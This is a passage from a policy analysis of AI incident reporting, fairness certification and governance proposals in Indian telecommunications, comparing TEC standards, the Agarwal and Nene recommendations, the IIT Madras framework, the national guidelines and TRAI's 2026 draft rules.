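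TEC followed with the official standard, TEC 57090:2025, which has almost the same title. A draft was circulating by June 2025 (Grover, *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you*, 2025), and TEC had released the final text by 24 December (Bansal, *India's Telecom Regulator Introduces a Framework to Document AI Incidents*, 2025). At a summit in February 2026, TEC's head, Syed Tausif Abbas, described the standard's 30 fields and said that it "is not mandatory" (Digital Watch, *AI Automation in Telecom*, 2026).

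Other bodies have their own formats. OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria. Agarwal is one of three editors of an ITU project, *Schema and Taxonomy for AI Incident Databases in Integrated Broadband Cable Networks*, which was still listed as "under study" in January 2026. Unless someone works out how the fields correspond, having several common formats could leave researchers with the same problem as before.

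### The eight recommendations

A format does not make anybody file a report. In their 2026 paper, Agarwal and Nene make eight recommendations, some of which would bind companies:

| Recommendation | What it involves | Mandatory or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting in telecom rules | Operators report high-risk incidents; affected customers can report too | Mandatory for operators, voluntary for customers |
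| A responsible agency | TEC or TRAI keeps an anonymised database, issues guidelines and penalises companies that do not comply | Government task, with penalties for companies |
| Risk assessment | Operators grade all their AI applications as low, limited, high or unacceptable risk, at set intervals and before major upgrades | Mandatory for operators |
| Incentives | Liability protection for good-faith reports, compliance benefits and access to anonymised industry findings | Encourages voluntary reports from vendors and customers, and fuller ones from operators |
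| Confidentiality | Reports conceal personal data, business secrets and the reporter's identity | Safeguard for all reports |
| Standard formats | The agency develops a telecom taxonomy and a common schema | Government task |
| Equipment certification | AI checks become part of MTCTE | Mandatory for suppliers |
| International cooperation | The ITU's work on computer incident response teams expands to other AI incidents | Voluntary, between countries |

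The mixture makes sense given why companies keep quiet. Drawing on research into cybersecurity and medical reporting, the authors list fear of losing clients, fear of regulators, uncertain liability and a shortage of trained staff. They also mention free riding, in which a company learns from others' reports without filing its own. A voluntary scheme does little to prevent free riding, which is an argument for making reporting mandatory and penalizing companies that don't comply. But outsiders can rarely detect a fault like the beam model's, so the agency would depend on the operator's honesty, and an operator that expected punishment for the fault might prefer not to look for it. The proposed penalties are for breaking the reporting and incident-management rules, not for the AI failure itself. Liability protection and anonymity should further reduce the risk of reporting honestly.

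Both protections need more detail. The authors do not say whether an operator that reported the beam model would be protected from claims by customers it had served badly. Anonymity also conflicts with the schema, which hides the submitter's details but has public fields for the deployer and developer. If Operator A reported a fault in its own network, the public record would name it. Deleting the name might not be enough, since India has few large mobile operators and the place and date could identify the company.

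TEC's own approach has been gentler than the call for penalties. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* describes a draft that emphasised learning from incidents.

### Difficulties and replies

The definition is broad enough to include routine faults. Agarwal and Nene's examples include a speech-recognition error that frustrates a customer and a model that raises costs by overreacting to changes in demand. The clause on unpredictable outcomes does not require any harm. In a market with over a billion subscribers, reports of such faults could make serious incidents hard to find. Agarwal and Nene would sort incidents into risk tiers and require reports only for the high-risk ones.

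It is unclear whether the beam model would be one of them. The tiers apply to AI applications, whereas the duty applies to incidents, and the authors do not explain how the two are connected. If the duty depends on severity, the beam fault looks moderate on the 2024 scale and the operator might not have to report it. If it depends on the application, a model that steers radio beams could well be high-risk, but the operator might then have to report trivial faults too. A threshold based on how many people get worse service, and for how long, would suit the example better.

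An operator also has to find a fault before reporting it, but the beam model passes the operator's standard tests. Regular risk assessments would help if the testers used data from the whole area. Customer reports might help a little, although someone with a slow connection cannot tell that AI is responsible.

The evidence for the scheme consists of legal analysis, research and industry writing on network AI, and plausible examples. Indian data on such failures are scarce, partly because nobody has to report them. The paper therefore shows that a harmful failure could go unreported, but not how often this happens or how much reporting would improve service. The authors acknowledge the lack of data and suggest a pilot in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled trial that the 2023 Act provides for. This is sensible, particularly if the pilot records how much staff time the reports take and whether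 one operator's report helps another fix the same fault.

The choice of agency raises a conflict of interest. Agarwal and Nene think that a government department might lack expertise and face such conflicts, while a private body might not seem neutral. They prefer an existing technical organisation under some government oversight, which would also avoid creating another regulator. TEC has the expertise, but it is part of the DoT, which also has administrative control of the state-owned operator BSNL. TEC could have to penalise BSNL, and it would be judging how well its own standard worked. TRAI, a separate statutory regulator, seems better placed to avoid these conflicts. Agarwal has worked at TEC, so an outside comparison of the two agencies would be more persuasive than his.

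### The IIT Madras framework

In October 2025, Raju and Ravindran, researchers at IIT Madras, published *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, which covers all sectors and a wider range of harms, including financial loss, psychological distress, deepfakes and threats to national security.

Their plan would require developers, deployers and providers to report every incident from a high-risk or unacceptable-risk system, however minor. Companies with lower-risk systems could report voluntarily, as could citizens, through a web portal or WhatsApp in regional languages. This is clearer than a duty to report "high-risk incidents", but the authors acknowledge that India has no official risk classification, so nobody can yet say whether incidents from the beam model would have to be reported. They also call for mandatory reporting by organisations that use AI in their daily operations, which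 seems to contradict the voluntary category.

Raju and Ravindran would send reports to an ombudsman body rather than a telecom agency. The body would oversee a federated database, meaning a set of regional or sector databases that a national one can search. They call it independent but would put its board under the government's IndiaAI Mission. Sector regulators would handle liability and could fine a company or order it to withdraw a system. Unlike Agarwal and Nene's plan, this separates the body that receives reports from those that punish companies. But fines would depend on the nature and severity of the incident, so a company that reports candidly could face a larger fine.

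The plans are compatible in principle, since a telecom database could be one part of the federation, and Raju and Ravindran cite TEC's schema as an example of sector-specific work. They would start with a closed group of developers and trusted organisations, and use deadlines from existing law where they can. For example, an AI incident that exposed personal data would fall under the 72-hour limit they cite for data breaches. There is no equivalent deadline for the beam model, and any new one would have to run from the day somebody discovered the fault, which could be months after the launch.

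## Voluntary guidelines and binding rules in India

The reporting duties Raju and Ravindran propose depend on an official risk classification, which India does not yet have. A few weeks after they published their plan, the government promised one in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), its policy for companies and regulators in every sector. The Guidelines rely mostly on voluntary measures, so they are a useful baseline for judging how much Agarwal wants to make compulsory.

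### The India AI Governance Guidelines

Published accounts disagree about when the Guidelines came out. Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a law firm's briefing, reports that MeitY issued them on 5 November 2025, after receiving more than 2,500 submissions on a draft. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's Press Information Bureau dated 15 February 2026, describes them as "releasing" at that month's AI Impact Summit. IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026) also gives February. The summit was a second launch. The correct publication date is the November one, since PIB's own references include a government document from that month.

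The drafting committee, which MeitY set up in July 2025, started from seven principles, or "sutras": trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandability by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. Most of these could appear in any country's AI policy. Innovation over restraint is more distinctive because it means that, all else being equal, the committee prefers responsible innovation to caution.

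MeitY would remain the lead ministry. A new AI Governance Group would coordinate policy across government, with advice from a Technology and Policy Expert Committee. The AI Safety Institute would do safety research and draft standards, metrics and test methods, while sector regulators would continue to enforce the rules in their own fields. The Governance Group would roughly fill the coordinating role missing from Agarwal and Nene's five-layer framework, although PIB does not mention any power to overrule a regulator.

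The committee advises companies to obey existing law and adopt voluntary principles, codes and standards on matters such as privacy and non-discrimination. Companies should also give people a way to complain, and should publish reports on the risks of their systems or, if the reports contain sensitive information, share them confidentially with regulators. The committee advises regulators to prioritise real and present harm and threats to life, livelihood or well-being. They should use the least burdensome instrument that is effective, and avoid "compliance-heavy requirements" such as mandatory approvals and licence conditions unless they consider them necessary.

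The action plan has three phases, but PIB gives no dates for them. In the short term, the government would develop the risk classification and prepare an incident database. In the medium term, it would open the database and publish common standards for fairness, cybersecurity, data integrity and content authentication. The committee gives less attention to audits, which it lists with self-certification and transparency reports as ways to strengthen accountability, without choosing between them.

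The committee thinks existing laws can deal with many AI risks, but it wants targeted amendments on classification, liability, data protection and copyright, and leaves entirely new laws for the long term. It would require complaint procedures, as well as human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors. The government has already gone further on AI-generated content, with 2026 amendments to its internet rules that shorten takedown deadlines.

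PIB concedes in its official summary that current voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and that companies need "meaningful pressure to comply". The recommendations that follow include graded liability and stronger enforcement, but it is unclear how much pressure companies would face before the government changes the law.

### Where Agarwal's proposals fit

Agarwal's work covers several items on the committee's list. TEC had a fairness standard two years before the Guidelines appeared, and its standard for incident databases followed about a month after them. The committee also leaves enforcement to sector regulators, as Agarwal and Nene prefer. These overlaps are not evidence that he influenced the committee. PIB's summary does not mention TEC, and by 2025 other bodies, including the OECD, were working on similar ideas about incidents.

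Agarwal and Nene differ from the committee mainly on what should be compulsory. The committee wants a national mechanism for reporting incidents, but PIB does not say that companies would have to use it. Agarwal and Nene would require operators to report high-risk incidents and assess risks regularly.

Agarwal and Nene's plan for equipment certification fits the committee's advice least well, because the committee tells regulators to avoid this kind of mandatory approval unless it is necessary. Agarwal and Nene would therefore need to show that certification is necessary, and they have not yet estimated how many failures a test before sale would prevent.

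### The software industry's objections

On 27 January 2023, during TEC's consultation on the draft fairness standard, BSA, a lobby group for software companies, addressed comments to Agarwal that argued against compulsory standards. *The Telecom Engineering Centre's Draft Standard on Fairness Assessment and Rating* (2023) supports voluntary standards and accepts that the public needs assurance about AI that could unlawfully discriminate. BSA's members include Microsoft, IBM and Cisco, so it had an obvious interest in keeping compliance costs low, but several of its objections are good.

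The draft acknowledged that the right fairness metric depends on the context, but it still prescribed how to score and test for bias. BSA thought this would add cost and complexity. It wanted TEC to instead list the factors companies should consider when choosing metrics, but TEC kept the Fairness Score. The recalculations of the score partly support BSA, since they show that a single figure can hide a failure on one metric. But BSA's proposal would make products even harder to compare, because each developer could pick the metrics that suited its product.

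BSA also opposed third-party audits. It argued that:

- experts had not agreed on standards for auditing AI bias
- auditors had no professional body to train them or enforce ethical rules
- good tools were scarce, so the quality of an audit would probably depend on its price
- auditors might misuse the sensitive data they received

It quoted Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, who called the AI audit ecosystem "immature, at best". That was a fair description in 2023, and India still has no publicly known certificate under the TEC standard. But this immaturity is a better argument for delay than for permanent self-assessment, because auditors are unlikely to build a profession until somebody requires or pays for their work. The privacy problem also looks manageable if auditors run their tests on the developer's own computers.

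BSA saw any assessment before a product goes on the market as a possible barrier to entry, and preferred that developers attest to their own compliance. It also noted that, under the draft, regulators in some sectors could require certificates from outside auditors, which it said would undermine a voluntary and flexible framework. Agarwal and Nene's later plan supports this reading, since it would make a voluntary fairness standard compulsory for telecom equipment. The government has not adopted the plan.

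The two sides are closer on other points. BSA wanted the standard to apply only to high-risk uses, such as AI in surgery, and not to tools such as speech-to-text. Agarwal and Nene also limit mandatory incident reports to high-risk cases, but they don't limit certification in this way. BSA also wanted separate duties for developers, who know the training data, and deployers, who see how the system performs and what customers complain about.

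Reliance Jio, one of India's largest mobile operators, was also cautious. In comments to TRAI, it proposed an advisory body to help sector regulators get high-risk developers to follow principles of responsible AI. It asked TRAI not to make any recommendations on AI in telecoms until that body and those principles existed (RJIL, 2022).

### Why Agarwal wants outside checks

Agarwal and Nene think a company's own tests can miss important faults. One example is the beam model, whose fault an outsider would find by measuring speeds across the whole area. They also mention that AI spam filters like those Bharti Airtel uses could block legitimate messages. An operator that counts only the spam it stops would think such a filter was working well.

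Their other reason is that companies have little incentive to disclose failures. Raju and Ravindran also reject a purely voluntary scheme.

These arguments justify some outside pressure, but they do not show that an audit would work. An auditor who reused the operator's test data would miss the beam fault, as the operator did. Outside assessment helps only if the assessor can collect new data or at least choose which data to test, which makes the assessment more expensive. BSA's warning about cheap audits also applies here.

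### Certification as a condition of sale

Suppose a supplier wants to sell Indian operators a 5G base station that uses AI to choose its beams. The supplier already needs a certificate under MTCTE, the compulsory testing regime for telecom equipment, but it can ignore the TEC fairness standard, which is voluntary. If the government added Agarwal and Nene's checks for fairness, robustness and security to MTCTE, the supplier could not sell the base station in India unless it passed them. The text of the fairness standard would not have to change, and the standard would remain voluntary for banks and hospitals.

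This is an efficient way to make a standard binding, because the testing regime already exists and suppliers already use it. The harder question is whether the tests would catch the right faults. TEC's fairness metrics compare groups of people, so a laboratory could treat location as the attribute. If 95% of users on the main road reached the target speed and only 70% of users elsewhere did, the gap would be 25 percentage points, well outside the 10% tolerance in Agarwal's 2022 paper. (These figures are invented.)

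But the supplier gets the certificate before the base station reaches the district. If the operator then trains or retrains the model on its own customers' data, the skew enters after the test, and the certificate would apply to a model that is no longer in use. Agarwal and Nene do not explain whether a retrained model would need a new certificate. Suppliers might put off useful repairs if every update required one, but the certificate would soon mean little if no update did.

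Robustness and security seem better suited to testing before sale, since a laboratory can simulate faulty inputs and attacks without knowing where the operator will install the equipment. However, TEC's planned robustness standard does not appear to have been published. MTCTE also covers equipment, so it might not apply at all to a spam filter that an operator builds for itself. Agarwal and Nene's periodic risk assessments could cover some of these gaps, which is a reason to treat certification as a first check and not as a substitute for testing in the live network.

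### TRAI's 2023 plan for a national authority

TRAI once favoured a much broader solution. On 20 July 2023, TRAI (2023) released recommendations on AI and big data in telecoms, in response to a 2019 request from the DoT. According to Legal 500's summary, TRAI wanted an independent statutory body, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India, and a regulatory framework for all sectors. High-risk uses that directly affect people would carry legally binding obligations. The authority would also coordinate with TEC on standards, according to Communications Today's *TRAI suggests risk-based approach to regulate AI*.

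Agarwal and Nene cite these recommendations in support of their own risk levels, but describe them as a framework "for the sector", although TRAI meant the framework to cover every sector. This matters because they oppose a national AI regulator, and the authority TRAI proposed could have settled the disputes between sector regulators that their scheme leaves open.

The government has not taken up the idea so far. In Lokmat Times' *TRAI's AI recommendations under govt review; MeitY engages academia on trustworthy AI*, TRAI's chairman said that the government had the recommendations and pointed to MeitY's research projects on trustworthy AI. The Guidelines then proposed a coordinating group instead of the statutory authority TRAI had wanted.

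### TRAI's draft of October 2026

By 2026 TRAI was working on rules for its own sector. The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026) reports that the chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, said at an industry event in September that companies should assess risks, keep logs of AI decisions and test models before using them. He also warned about systems that classify legitimate customers or messages as harmful, the same worry as with the spam filter.

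About six weeks later, on 30 October, TRAI published draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecom networks and services. Their official purpose, according to IANS, is to apply the India AI Governance Guidelines consistently in telecoms. The draft covers licensed service providers and other companies authorised to build or run networks. Each company would need a board-approved AI policy and a governance and safety committee under a senior executive. A designated officer would have to approve every AI system before use.

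Companies would sort their systems into high, medium and low risk. Kumar (2026), in *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*, suggests that software managing network traffic could be high-risk, while a chatbot for routine queries might be lower-risk. Before deploying a system, companies would check that it works correctly and reliably and produces fair results. Staff would then monitor it and step in when it makes a wrong decision.

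EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026) gives a fuller summary, which allows a comparison with Agarwal and Nene's plan:

| Issue | Agarwal and Nene | TRAI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classes for AI systems | Low, limited, high, unacceptable | Low, medium, high |
| Review | At set intervals, before major upgrades and in regulatory audits | Policy and systems at least once a financial year |
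| Checks before use | Fairness, robustness and security tests within MTCTE | Validation, conformity and impact assessments; approval by the company's own officer |
| Purchased AI | Supplier must get the equipment certified | Operator answers for the outcomes |
| Incidents to report | High-risk incidents | Critical and high-severity incidents; the company records and investigates all others |
| Database | Anonymised, run by TEC or TRAI | One central database for incidents, another for harm to users |
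| Penalties | For failing to report or manage incidents | None mentioned in EconoTimes' summary |

The two plans also share some language. Business Standard quotes a passage in which TRAI warns of "unintended model behavior such as model drift, and adversarial attacks" that could affect "the resilience of telecommunications infrastructure, particularly in its critical components". Both phrases appear word for word in the introduction to Agarwal and Nene's paper. Somebody at TRAI may have used the paper, or both texts may be based on a third source. The shared wording only describes risks, so it does not show that TRAI took its rules from Agarwal.

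TRAI's draft is clearer on incident reports because it has one scale for systems and a separate four-level severity scale for incidents. The beam model would probably be a high-risk system and its fault a moderate incident, which the operator would have to record and investigate but not report to TRAI. That keeps trivial reports away from the regulator, but it could hide a pattern if several operators had the same moderate fault. The central databases might reveal the pattern, depending on who runs them and who can read them, but EconoTimes does not specify either.

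The largest difference is over who checks the systems. TRAI would have operators assess their own, which is closer to what BSA wanted in 2023 than to what Agarwal and Nene want now. "Conformity assessment" normally means checking a product against a stated requirement, but EconoTimes names no TEC standard and does not mention certificates or outside assessors. If operators can choose the requirement, one could test its beam model on the same skewed data and approve it.

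The rule on purchased AI could still create demand for certificates. It would hold an operator accountable "irrespective of whether AI systems are developed internally" or bought, according to Business Standard, which quotes the rule. Operators would then have good reason to ask suppliers for evidence that their products work, and a certificate under the TEC standard would be one convenient form of evidence. If enough operators required certificates in their contracts, the standard would bind suppliers without any change to MTCTE. Small operators might lack the bargaining power to insist, and BSA could reasonably object that a deployer cannot answer for training data it has never seen.

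It is not yet clear how binding the final document would be. TRAI calls it "guidelines", although it labels several of its other 2026 consultations draft regulations. Some of the wording reads like a legal duty, such as the statement that serious incidents "shall be informed to TRAI". But EconoTimes reports no legal basis for such a duty and no consequence for ignoring it. Without them, the draft could amount to a more detailed version of the voluntary approach.

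Comments were due on 27 November, but TRAI posted a letter extending the consultation and still listed it as open on 5 December 2026. The draft sets no date for a final decision.
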